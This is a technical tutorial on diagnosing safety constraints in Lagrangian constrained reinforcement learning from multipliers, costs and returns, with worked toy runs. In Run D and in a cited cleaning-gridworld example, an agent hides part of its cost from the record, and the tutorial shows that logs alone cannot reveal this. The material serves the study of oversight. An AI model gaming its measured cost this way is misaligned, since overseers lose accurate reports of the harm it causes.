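# Reading Training Logs to Tell Whether a Safety Constraint Is Binding, Slack or Misspecified

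## Constraints, multipliers and the possible verdicts

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a program scores the outcome, and training makes the actions that scored well more likely. If some actions can do damage, developers often add a safety constraint, which caps some measure of harm, such as collisions per simulated drive or harmful replies per thousand conversations. Training then seeks the highest score it can reach without exceeding the cap. When a run ends under the cap, someone has to judge whether the cap changed what the system learned. It may have kept the system away from dangerous behaviour that would have scored well. But if dangerous behaviour would not have scored well anyway, training without the cap would have produced much the same system.

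A final cost well below the limit does not by itself show that a constraint is slack. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot on a navigation task with a cost limit of 25. In one setting, the average cost over ten runs ended at 4.75 because a fixed penalty, stronger than the limit required, had pushed it down throughout training. Weaker penalties on the same task let the cost rise. Spoor and colleagues attribute the excessive penalty to smoothing in the curve they used to choose it.

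### The constrained problem

The policy π is the rule by which the system chooses an action in each situation, usually a neural network. An episode is one attempt at the task. The return J_R(π) is the sum of the rewards the system collects at each step of an episode, averaged over episodes. The cost J_C(π) is calculated the same way from a second signal that represents harm, which might be 1 whenever a robot touches a hazard and 0 otherwise. The limit d is the highest average cost that the constraint allows. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) calls it "a human-selected hyperparameter", meaning a setting that people fix and training does not change.

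Together these make up a constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action taken in it. The problem is to

maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible. Since the inequality concerns an average, a policy with a cost of 0 in half of its episodes and 50 in the other half is feasible at d = 25. The theory tends to discount future rewards and costs, multiplying those t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. Practical systems often apply the limit to the undiscounted episode total instead, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) did in the robot experiments in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. A cost of 1 at every step of a 1,000-step episode adds up to 1,000 without discounting and about 100 with γ = 0.99, so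 the same d can be strict for the undiscounted total and loose for the discounted one.

A limit on cost is easier to state than a fixed penalty, which subtracts some multiple of the cost from the reward. Ray and colleagues argue that nobody can check before training which multiple corresponds to a desired level of safety. Too small a penalty leaves the policy unsafe, and too large a one may prevent it from learning anything. With a limit, developers can use the widely used Lagrangian methods, which search for the right multiple during training.

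### The Lagrangian and the multiplier update

These methods fold the constraint into a single objective, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is never negative. The aim is to find the policy that makes L as high as possible when λ takes whatever value makes L lowest for that policy. If a policy's cost exceeds d, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers L without limit. If the cost is below d, the bracket is negative, the λ that makes L lowest is zero, and L equals the return. The policy that does best in its worst case is therefore the best feasible policy. OmniSafe's *Lagrange Duality*, a page in the manual of a toolkit for safe reinforcement learning, sets out this argument as two short lemmas.

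In practice an algorithm alternates between the policy and the multiplier. While λ stays put, the algorithm improves the policy on the combined reward r − λc, where r and c are the reward and cost of a single step. The limit does not appear in that combined reward, because the term λd is the same for every policy. It reaches the policy only through λ, which the algorithm adjusts by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d))

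Here J_C is the cost measured in recent episodes and η is a small positive step size. With η = 0.01 and d = 25, a measured cost of 35 raises λ by 0.1, and a measured cost of 15 lowers λ by 0.1, stopping at zero. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), an early use of this scheme with deep networks, updates the policy on a faster timescale than λ so the policy has time to respond to each new penalty.

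Apart from the clipping at zero, λ is η times the running total of how far past costs lay above or below the limit. This gives a bound you can compute from a log. Over K updates, the average measured cost exceeds the limit by at most (λ_K − λ_0)/(ηK), where λ_0 and λ_K are the first and last values of the multiplier. If λ climbs from 0 to 3 over 1,000 updates with η = 0.01, the average excess is at most 0.3. The bound assumes the plain rule above with a constant η. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves a version for a more elaborate training loop, and notes that the bound doesn't limit how many episodes break the constraint or show that training converges.

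### The multiplier as a price

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a small example that shows what λ should be once the search has finished. The problem is to minimise x² subject to x ≥ 1, and the answer is x = 1, with value 1. Replacing the constraint with a penalty of λ for each unit by which x falls short of 1 changes the task to minimising x² + λ(1 − x). The minimum is at x = λ/2 and has the value λ − λ²/4, which is greatest at λ = 2. With that λ, the penalised problem has the same answer as the constrained one, x = 1. If the constraint tightens slightly to x ≥ 1.01, the best value worsens from 1 to 1.0201, or about 2 per unit of tightening, which matches λ. If the constraint were x ≥ −1 instead, the unconstrained minimum at x = 0 would already satisfy it, and the right λ would be zero.

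The same pattern holds for policies. Let π⋆ be the best feasible policy and λ⋆ the optimal multiplier. Then

λ⋆ (J_C(π⋆) − d) = 0,

a condition known as complementary slackness: either the multiplier is zero or the cost equals the limit. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, give a short proof for optimisation problems in general, and it carries over directly. Assume that the highest value of L at λ⋆, over all policies, equals the best feasible return J_R(π⋆). The policy π⋆ is one of those policies, so L(π⋆, λ⋆) can be no higher than J_R(π⋆). But L(π⋆, λ⋆) is J_R(π⋆) plus λ⋆(d − J_C(π⋆)), and the added term cannot be negative, because π⋆ is feasible. It must therefore be zero.

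So if λ⋆ is positive, the cost is exactly at the limit, and if the cost is below the limit, λ⋆ is zero. A cost exactly at the limit doesn't imply that λ⋆ is positive, because λ⋆ can also be zero there if the policy that is best for reward alone has a cost of exactly d.

J⋆(d) is the highest return achievable under the limit d. Plotting it against d gives the cost-return curve. Where the curve is smooth, its slope is λ⋆, the return gained per unit of extra allowed cost. Economists call this a shadow price. *CLAUSE* (2025) trains a question-answering system under separate caps on tokens, delay and the amount of material it retrieves. It interprets its multipliers as shadow prices, so the token multiplier is the accuracy gained from each additional token.

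The multiplier λ⋆ gives an upper bound on the best return after a change of any size in the limit. Boyd and Vandenberghe's inequality, rewritten for maximisation, is J⋆(d + u) ≤ J⋆(d) + λ⋆u, where u is the change in the limit d. If λ⋆ is 0.4, raising the limit from 25 to 30 adds at most 2 to the return, while lowering it from 25 to 20 reduces the return by at least 2, and perhaps by far more. A small multiplier is therefore good evidence that loosening the limit would add little to the return, but it doesn't show that tightening the limit would have a small effect.

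The size of λ⋆ also depends on units. Stooke and colleagues note that multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes λ⋆ ten times larger. A logged value of 5 therefore can't be judged high or low without knowing the scales of reward and cost.

A policy that is already safe gives an upper bound on λ⋆. If its cost is a margin ξ below the limit, λ⋆ is at most the gap between J⋆(d) and that policy's return, divided by ξ. For example, if a cautious policy has return 10 and cost 15, the limit is 25 and the best feasible return is 40, then λ⋆ is at most (40 − 10)/(25 − 15) = 3. The best return without the constraint can replace J⋆(d), but this gives a looser bound. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses this kind of margin to bound its multiplier, and therefore the return that a looser limit could add. A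 run whose multiplier is far above the bound has not reached its optimum.

### What each verdict means

A constraint is slack if at least one policy that maximizes reward alone also meets the limit, so removing the constraint would not raise the highest achievable return. It is binding if every policy with the highest return breaks the limit but some other policy meets it. Without the constraint, return and cost would then both be higher. A constraint is unreachable, or infeasible, if no policy available to the training method can bring the cost down to the limit. This depends on the network being trained, since one that is small or lacks some information about its surroundings may be unable to meet a limit that another network could.

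Benchmark designers try to rule out slack constraints. Ray and colleagues ran unconstrained algorithms on their tasks to show that performing well did not automatically make an agent safe. Stooke and colleagues ran the same check before comparing their methods.

These definitions all compare the recorded cost with the limit. A constraint is misspecified when those two numbers don't express the safety requirement that people meant, so it can be both binding and misspecified. The limit itself may be wrong. Spoor and colleagues observe that practitioners often set it arbitrarily, without considering how restrictive it is. A limit that is too loose permits harm that nobody meant to permit. If the limit is too tight, the policy may fail to learn its task, a risk that *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024) warns of when thresholds are arbitrarily small. An unreachable limit is the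 extreme case, at least if the people who set it expected the system to comply.

The fault may instead lie in the cost function, which can omit a harm or count something harmless. Ray and colleagues acknowledge a standing criticism of the approach, that a mistake in the cost function can produce an unsafe system just as a mistake in the reward can. If the recorded cost omits the harm entirely, the constraint may look slack in the log. The log looks different when the multiplier and the policy use different versions of the cost. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* constructs a one-step problem in which the multiplier follows the measured cost, while the policy trains on a learned prediction of cost that misses the unsafe action. The multiplier grows without bound and the policy stays unsafe, because nothing in the policy's training signal favours lower cost. From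 the log alone, this would look like a limit that cannot be met.

The table lists the records expected under each verdict in an ideal run, meaning one long enough for the policy to reach its best response to every value of λ.

| Verdict | Multiplier λ | Cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Settles at a positive value | Settles at the limit | Settles below the return of a run without the constraint |
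| Slack | Falls to zero and stays there | Settles at or below the limit | Equals the return of a run without the constraint |
| Unreachable | Rises without end | Settles at the lowest achievable level, above the limit | Equals the return of the lowest-cost policy, often a poor one |
| Misspecified: wrong limit, but reachable | As for binding or slack | As for binding or slack | As for binding or slack |
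| Misspecified: wrong cost | As for any of binding, slack or unreachable | As for the same verdict, while the actual harm can differ | As for the same verdict |

The last two rows have no pattern of their own, so evidence of misspecification has to come from outside these three curves.

When no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier in an idealised run eventually grows linearly. If the lowest achievable cost is 30, the limit is 25 and η is 0.01, λ then gains 0.05 at every update until training stops. Real runs often break down before this linear growth becomes clear. In a navigation experiment in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the multiplier on an unsatisfied constraint kept growing until the network's estimates of future reward diverged and performance collapsed. With normalised multipliers, the algorithm could satisfy the behavioural requirements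 when they were imposed one at a time, so a rapidly growing multiplier does not prove that a limit is unreachable.

The cost in a real run also doesn't sit exactly on the limit when the constraint binds. On the navigation task with a limit of 25, Spoor and colleagues' runs with the plain update rule finished at an average cost of 19.94, with a standard deviation of 7.73 across runs. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), whose method learns a separate multiplier for each situation, also reports active constraints with finite multipliers where the estimated costs differed from the threshold. It counts any multiplier above 2 as infinite, a cut-off that depends on the scale of the rewards and costs in that experiment.

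### The zero duality gap, and how nearly a real run meets its conditions

The proof of complementary slackness assumed that the highest value of L at the optimal multiplier equals the best feasible return. That value can be larger than the best feasible return, and the difference is called the duality gap. When there is a gap, the multiplier may not equal the rate at which the best feasible return rises as the constraint is loosened. Convex problems normally have no gap, but constrained reinforcement learning is not convex in the policy, so this result does not apply to it.

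Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is still zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). The proof uses the frequencies with which a policy visits each combination of situation and action. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, and for any blend of two policies' frequencies, some policy has exactly the blended frequencies. So if one policy earns 40 at a cost of 50 and another earns 20 at a cost of 10, an equal blend gives a policy that earns 30 at a cost of 30. The cost-return curve therefore never dips below a straight line between two of its points, which means that there is no duality gap and that the optimal multiplier can only fall or stay level as the limit loosens.

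Slater's condition fails when no policy can meet the limit. It also fails when the limit is zero and the cost cannot be negative, as with a count of collisions, because no policy can get below the limit. In the second case, a finite optimal multiplier may not exist even when some policies have zero cost.

The theorem also covers every possible policy, but a network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting gap. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε, the gap is at most ε/(1 − γ) times the sum of the largest single-step reward and λ times the largest single-step cost, where λ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. The guarantee is therefore loosest when λ is large, which means that tightening the limit further would sacrifice a lot of reward. They concede that most networks in use don't meet this assumption,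 because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. For example, a car with such a policy can't choose randomly between swerving left and swerving right without sometimes driving straight on.

Training time is another difficulty. Their convergence result assumes that the learning algorithm finds a near-optimal policy for every value of λ, and even then the multiplier may need many updates. With λ starting at zero, an optimal multiplier of 4 and η = 0.01, the bound allows up to 8,000 updates to come within 0.1 of the optimal value, ignoring other error terms. Actual runs seldom train the policy to completion between updates, so λ can drift away from its optimal value even if it starts there, as Stooke and colleagues note. Paternain and colleagues measured the effect of incomplete training in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal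 by one of two bridges and avoid the shorter, unsafe one with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when they solved for the best route exactly at each λ. It shrank more slowly with a single step of policy improvement at each λ, and their theory guarantees only that it ends up near zero. Coarser policies, which had to treat neighbouring squares alike, left larger gaps.

The result also assumes an environment with fixed rules. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) requires the constraint to hold across a range of possible environments, and gives an example where this makes the duality gap positive. The gap is zero again when the range contains only one environment.

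Even a gap of exactly zero does not guarantee that training delivers the best policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that moves between a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and should spend the rest at the base. Choosing at random between the two moves available at each point solves the problem. But at the optimal multipliers, which are both 1, every location is worth the same, so every policy maximises the Lagrangian and the multipliers don't help choose between them. At other values the best response is to shuttle in and out of the base or to stay at one site for good, and neither meets the requirements. In the paper's runs, the multipliers rose and fell, the policy jumped from one extreme to the other, and the agent met its requirements only on average over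 time. The average cost in a training log can therefore sit exactly at the limit while the policy saved at the last step violates it.

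## Four small training runs whose answers are known

A constructed problem small enough to solve by hand shows what the log looks like when the correct verdict is known in advance. A vehicle chooses a speed x between 2 and 10. Its return is 10x − x²/2, so driving faster always increases the return, though by less and less as x approaches 10. Its cost is x. Without a constraint, the vehicle drives at 10 and gets a return of 50.

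For a given multiplier λ, the vehicle maximises 10x − x²/2 − λx. The best speed is 10 − λ or 2, whichever is higher, and the vehicle adopts it at once. The multiplier starts at 0 and follows the plain update rule with η = 0.1. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the name dual descent for methods like this, which solve for the best policy at each λ before updating λ.

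### Run A: a limit of 6, which binds

With d = 6, each update replaces λ with 0.9λ + 0.4. After k updates, λ = 4(1 − 0.9^k), which approaches 4. The speed approaches 6 and the return approaches 42, so the constraint lowers the cost by 4 and the return by 8.

The final multiplier λ should equal the rate at which the achievable return rises as the limit is raised, and it does. Raising the limit from 6 to 6.1 would increase the return by 0.395, to 42.395, close to the gain predicted from λ, 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. At a limit of d the rate is 10 − d, so it falls steadily from 8 at a limit of 2 to zero at a limit of 10. Trained robots give less regular curves. For a simulated one-legged hopper, Spoor and colleagues found that the curve was steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again beyond that.

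The cost in run A approaches 6 from above without reaching it, so a strict count would record a violation at every update, even though the excess is only 0.02 by update 50.

### Run B: a limit of 12, which is slack

The unconstrained speed of 10 is below 12, so every update pushes λ down and clipping holds it at zero. The vehicle keeps driving at 10, for a return of 50.

The starting value can briefly hide this. Spoor and colleagues started their multipliers at 1. If run B did the same, λ would fall to 0.7, 0.43 and 0.19, then reach zero at the fourth update. The early values would be positive only because λ started at 1.

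### Run C: a limit of 1, which is unreachable

The vehicle cannot drive slower than 2. At first λ follows 9(1 − 0.9^k), a curve that approaches 9, the value at which a speed of 1 would be best. λ passes 8 at update 21. From then on the speed stays at 2 and the cost stays 1 above the limit, so λ keeps rising indefinitely by 0.1 per update.

Many training programs put a ceiling on λ. OmniSafe's code accepts an optional upper bound, and Spoor and colleagues list a maximum penalty of 100 for one of their two update rules. With a ceiling of 10 in run C, λ goes flat at update 41. Cost and return have been flat since update 21. The cost is still twice the limit, although all three curves look as if training has converged. Yu, Song and colleagues propose a different update with a bounded multiplier in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and call the multiplier saturated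 when it is at the upper bound. They note that clipping can hold a multiplier constant while the signal driving it is not zero.

A ceiling that is too low produces the opposite error. In run A, a ceiling of 3 would stop λ at update 14 and leave the cost at 7, above the limit of 6. The limit would then look unreachable in the log, although the vehicle can drive at 6. *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (2022) avoids this by setting the ceiling at twice an upper bound on the optimal multiplier. Here the bound is the largest possible return divided by the margin by which the safest policy meets the limit. In run A the largest return is 50 and the margin is 4, so the bound is 12.5 and the ceiling is 25. In run C no policy meets the limit, so there is no margin to divide by.

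A ceiling does shorten the delay after a wrong limit is corrected. Suppose someone notices the mistake in run C at update 100 and changes the limit to 6. Without a ceiling, λ is 15.9 at that point and falls by 0.4 per update, so the vehicle stays at its lowest speed for about 20 updates before it starts to speed up. With a ceiling of 10, the delay is about five updates.

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* tested a similar change on a simulated agent. For the first 7.5 million steps the agent had to avoid touching the ground, which was impossible, and for the last 2.5 million it had a feasible requirement. An unbounded multiplier grew until learning collapsed. Normalising the multipliers, so that the weights on the reward and the constraints always summed to one, kept learning stable.

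### Run D: a limit of 6 on the wrong cost

In the last run the limit is again 6, but the vehicle can hide y units of cost from the record by giving up y²/2 of return. The recorded cost is x − y, while the true cost is still x. Each hidden unit saves λ in penalties, and the marginal loss of return is y, so the vehicle hides y = λ units. The best speed is still 10 − λ, so the recorded cost is 10 − 2λ, and the update rule gives λ = 2(1 − 0.8^k).

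The run settles at λ = 2, with a speed of 8 and 2 units hidden. The recorded cost is 6, the true cost is 8 and the return is 46. The recorded cost has fallen by 4 units, 2 from slower driving and 2 from concealment. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) models the same division in people who face an evaluator and can put effort into the quality the evaluator cares about or into measured features that stand for it. A cleaning agent in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) could likewise raise its recorded score by covering dirt.

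### The four logs compared

Each row of the table gives λ after the listed number of updates and the results of the vehicle's best response to that λ. A real log would not contain the true cost.

| Run | Update | λ | Recorded cost | True cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (limit 6) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| | 10 | 2.61 | 7.39 | 7.39 | 46.61 |
| | 21 | 3.56 | 6.44 | 6.44 | 43.65 |
| | 50 | 3.98 | 6.02 | 6.02 | 42.08 |
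| | 100 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 42.00 |
| B (limit 12) | 0, 10, 21, 50 and 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| C (limit 1) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| | 10 | 5.86 | 4.14 | 4.14 | 32.82 |
| | 21 | 8.02 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| | 50 | 10.92 (10 with the ceiling) | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| | 100 | 15.92 (10 with the ceiling) | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| D (limit 6, some cost hidden) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| | 10 | 1.79 | 6.43 | 8.21 | 46.81 |
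| | 21 | 1.98 | 6.04 | 8.02 | 46.07 |
| | 50 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 8.00 | 46.00 |
| | 100 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 8.00 | 46.00 |

By update 100, the log distinguishes every pair of runs except A and D. Run B differs from the other three because its multiplier is zero and its cost is below the limit. Run C differs from A and D because its cost has stopped falling while still above the limit. The ceiling removes the difference in the shape of λ, but not the difference in cost. At update 10, runs A and C both have a rising multiplier and a falling cost that is still above the limit, and the shape of the curves does not show which run will reach its limit.

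Runs A and D cannot be told apart from the log alone. Their numbers differ, but someone who has only run D's log cannot know that the multiplier should have been 4. Suppose another vehicle has a return of 25 + 5x − x²/4 and its recorded cost is always its true cost. At a given λ its best speed is 10 − 2λ and its return is 50 − λ². Under a limit of 6, it would produce exactly the same multiplier, recorded cost and return as run D at every update, but its constraint would actually bind. Since the two logs are identical, no analysis of them can distinguish concealment from a constraint that can be met with little loss of return.

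Some natural checks also fail to reveal that run D's recorded cost differs from its true cost. Raising the limit to 6.1 increases the return by 0.1975, close to the 0.2 that λ predicts, because λ correctly measures how much the return rises per unit of recorded cost allowed. Training without the constraint doesn't reveal the difference either. The vehicle hides cost only when a penalty makes hiding worthwhile, so without one the recorded and true costs are equal.

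Outside information can show whether the true speed is 6. A separate speed measurement would give 8, and someone who knew that honest driving at 6 earns only 42 would find a return of 46 suspicious. In the economic model of *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), a designer sees a single action that depends on both a person's natural behaviour and their ability to game the rule. The designer can still estimate the natural behaviour because the model supplies the joint distribution of the two traits, but a training log includes no such distribution. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a related result: without some assumption about how the recorded reward can be wrong, every policy risks performing badly on the true reward.

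### What real training adds

The vehicle finds its best speed instantly, but a neural network improves gradually. Suppose that in run A the vehicle moves only 2% of the way towards its best speed before each change in λ. The multiplier then climbs to 10.2 at update 46, far above its proper value of 4, because the cost has stayed above the limit until then. The cost falls to 4.1 around update 83 and rises back to 6.9 around update 155. Someone who stopped at update 46 might suspect that the limit was unreachable, and someone who looked only at the cost at update 83 might think it was slack.

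In this example λ peaks as the cost crosses the limit, a quarter of a cycle after the cost peaks. Stooke and colleagues saw the same lag in robot training and reduced the swings with PID control, which also responds to the current excess and to how fast the cost is rising. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes oscillation and frequent violations with both the plain and the PID updates.

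Measured costs are also noisy because each comes from a limited number of episodes. If the measurements in run A had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, λ would fluctuate around 4 with a standard deviation of about 0.23, and roughly half of the cost readings would be above the limit. In run B, a single reading of 13 would raise λ to 0.1, and an accurate reading at the next update would return it to zero. Differences between separate runs can be much larger. Spoor and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged runner to go fast under a speed constraint with a cost limit of 25. Over ten runs, the plain update gave an average cost of 22.26 with a standard deviation of 15.09. They warn that a method with a good average can still violate the constraint in individual runs.

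Unlike the plain update rule, the one that Yu and colleagues propose adds two averages of the cost, one of which gives more weight to high-scoring episodes. This can make λ positive while the policy is still within its limit. In the constructed problem, both averages equal x. With the rule's smoothing parameter at 0.1, λ in run B would be 0.1(2x − 12), and it would settle at 0.67 with a speed of 9.33. The limit of 12 would still be slack, but the positive λ would slow the vehicle slightly.

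If every reward in run A were ten times larger, λ would have to reach 40. With the same η, it would be only 25.4 after 100 updates, and the cost would still be 7.46. Some programs rescale the λ update rather than the rewards. *Goal-Oriented Bundle Management and Flow Control for Deep-Space Communications via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the excess cost by a constant before updating λ, which changes how fast λ moves but not the constraint.

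Others rescale the signal the policy receives. OmniSafe's version of PPO, a standard training algorithm, logs λ but divides the combined reward and cost signal by 1 + λ, so the weight on cost is λ/(1 + λ). In run C without a ceiling, the logged multiplier would rise from 8.0 to 15.9 between updates 21 and 100, while the weight on cost would rise only from 0.89 to 0.94.

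## What to record, and whether the multiplier reaches the policy

A rising λ does not always give the cost much more influence on the policy, as run C showed. In programs that normalise rewards and costs, the logged multiplier and the cost's actual weight can diverge much further. A useful log therefore records both the values that drove the multiplier's updates and how strongly the cost moved the policy.

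### The minimum record for each constraint

In the table, the gradient of the return (or cost) is the direction in which changing the network's parameters increases it fastest, and the gradient's size is the rate of that increase. The cost critic is a second network that predicts the cost still to come from each situation. Many algorithms use its predictions to update the policy.

| Record | Mistake it rules out |
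|---|---|
| λ before and after clipping | Taking a multiplier stuck at zero or at its ceiling for one that has settled |
| Starting value, floor, ceiling, step size and update rule of λ | Treating a positive λ as a sign of a binding constraint when the settings alone keep it positive |
| Cost used in each update of λ, and the number of samples behind it | Blaming the limit when λ followed old or scarce measurements |
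| Cost in separate evaluation | Accepting a policy that meets the limit only under training conditions |
| Return in the original units of reward | Taking a change in normalisation for a change in performance |
| Sizes of the reward and cost gradients | Assuming that a large λ has a large effect, or a small λ a small one |
| Error of the cost critic | Blaming the limit when the policy learned from wrong predictions of cost |

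The value of λ before clipping shows whether the cost is raising or lowering it. In run B it is −0.2 at every update, because the cost is 2 below the limit and η is 0.1. A value that stayed near zero would mean the cost was close to the limit.

The rule that a positive multiplier λ means the cost is exactly at the limit holds only once λ has settled below its ceiling. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), which covers training agents under limits on how often they overspend a budget, therefore states the rule only for uncapped multipliers.

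A floor on the multiplier λ can also make its log misleading. In *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) trained a controller for a hybrid truck that had to finish each trip with its battery between 54.8% and 55.2% charged. They gave each multiplier a floor, normally 30% of its ceiling, because without one the multiplier decayed towards zero while the policy still missed that range in evaluation. In variants with a looser test for raising λ, the multipliers stayed at their floors for more than 97% of the last 100 updates. A plot of λ alone would show a steady positive value there, although the update rule was pushing λ down.

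A small step size can have the same effect for a while. *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer questions about images, and required the written reasoning to agree with the answer in at least 95% of correct responses. The multiplier started at 1, with a step size of 0.05 and a ceiling of 5. Even if every response had met the requirement, λ would have fallen by only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 per update, taking 400 updates to reach zero. λ could therefore still be positive at update 300 even if no response had ever violated the constraint.

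The record should also include the multiplier's update rule. *Lagrangian Methods*, a manual page for the safe reinforcement learning library SafePO, describes a multiplier that the Adam optimiser updates with a step size of 0.035. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so its first step is about 0.035 whether the cost exceeds the limit by 1 or by 25. The multiplier is therefore not a running total of past excesses, so the bound given earlier on the average excess does not apply. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that Lagrangian methods were sensitive to the multiplier's step size and that oscillations in λ distorted the learning curves.

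λ is hard to recover after training if it wasn't logged. Yu and colleagues had to retrain PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method, with multiplier logging on before they could compare it with their own method. They could compute their other measures, such as the average excess over the limit and how often the cost crossed it, from the logged cost alone. Rebuilding λ would have required the exact cost used in every update and all the settings in the second row of the table.

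### Which cost the log contains

The cost used to update λ may come from an earlier policy. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports preliminary experiments that updated the multipliers very often from a large store of samples, many from earlier policies. The multipliers overshot and did not settle. Using only fresh samples avoids this but leaves fewer of them, so the estimate is noisier. Kancheti and colleagues update a multiplier when a batch contains at least eight relevant responses. With eight responses and a true agreement rate of 95%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, larger than the 5 points between the threshold and a perfect score.

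A policy usually adds randomness to its actions during training to explore, but in evaluation and use it often takes its average action instead. Rownak and colleagues compared their method with a baseline, a version of PPO-Lagrangian. Late in training, 99.9% of the baseline's trips ended inside the battery band, against 99.7% for their method. They then removed the randomness and tested 32 ways of weighting fuel use, emissions and other objectives. On a route outside the training set, the baseline ended trips inside the band for an average of 5.1 of the 32 weightings, and their method for 26.7.

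The new route explains part of that gap, but the problem also appeared on a training route. In two of the baseline's ten runs there, most solutions finished 0.7 to 8.2 percentage points below the band (26 of 32 in one run and 30 of 32 in the other), although more than 99.7% of training trips on that route had met it. Rownak and colleagues prove that when the policy acts without randomness, its violation is at most the average violation in training plus a term that grows with the variance of the actions and with the curvature of the final charge as a function of those actions. Meeting the constraint in training therefore doesn't guarantee that the deployed policy will meet it.

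A constraint that is met on the training data can also fail on new data. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained language models to solve school mathematics problems in few words, with minimum rates of correct answers as constraints. The models met all the thresholds on the training problems, but on the test problems the model with a 90% threshold scored 80.2%, and a larger one with a 95% threshold scored 88.7%. When another model does the scoring, its mistakes are a further reason to measure the constraint separately in training and evaluation. Kancheti and colleagues used different models as judges in training and evaluation, so that a policy could not score well in evaluation just by suiting the training judge.

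Errors in the cost critic affect the policy but not λ, at least when λ is updated from measured cost. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists among common failures a policy so cautious that it is useless, which can result from a multiplier that is too large or a critic that overestimates risk. Comparing the critic's predictions with the costs that followed shows which is the cause. An error that is the same everywhere does little harm because the policy update depends on differences between actions, so the comparison should be broken down by situation. The comparison also requires a critic for cost alone. Stooke and colleagues train separate critics for reward and cost because λ can change quickly, and a single critic for r − λc would be out of date after every change.

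Some systems also have a filter that replaces unsafe actions before they take effect. Bista recommends reporting how often the filter intervenes. The filter can keep the cost low even while the policy keeps proposing unsafe actions, so without that number the constraint could look slack.

### Discounted and undiscounted cost

In many programs, the multiplier and the policy use different totals of the same cost. Stooke and colleagues update λ from an episode's undiscounted cost but train the policy on cost estimates discounted at γ = 0.99. SafePO's settings do the same. The difference matters most when harm comes long after the action that caused it.

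Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 immediately and causes a cost of 1 after 200 steps. In undiscounted totals, the action stops being worthwhile once λ exceeds 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the policy counts the cost as only 0.99^200, or about 0.13, so the action remains worthwhile until λ reaches about 7.5. If the harm came 500 steps later, λ would have to reach about 150. In the log, the multiplier would climb far above the true trade-off between reward and cost while the cost stayed over the limit. An unreachable limit would look similar, but here the discount is the cause. Recording both discounted and undiscounted totals reveals the problem, because the undiscounted cost can stay high while the discounted cost is close to zero.

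Delay can weaken the signal even without discounting. The truck's battery constraint applies only at the end of trips of 2,947 to 8,156 steps, and Rownak and colleagues do not discount. They add intermediate rewards that guide the battery's charge towards the band. When they removed these rewards, the multipliers rose to their ceilings, but the charge still finished up to 12 percentage points below the band. The charge could reach the band with the intermediate rewards, so the multipliers hitting their ceilings did not show that the limit was impossible to meet.

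### Why the size of λ means nothing alone

The ideal λ grows in proportion to the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ρ turns the Lagrangian into

ρJ_R − λ(J_C − d) = ρ [J_R − (λ/ρ)(J_C − d)].

The bracket is the original Lagrangian with λ/ρ in place of λ. Changing the units of cost has the opposite effect. If the cost and the limit both become ten times larger, the ideal λ becomes ten times smaller.

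Stooke and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 25. They multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10 and changed nothing else. The multipliers differed by roughly a factor of ten from one run to the next, and the one for the largest rewards had not reached its full value by the end of training. The cost and return curves also differed greatly, because the multiplier's step size had stayed the same. The balance between reward and cost can also shift within a single run, as the policy learns to collect more reward.

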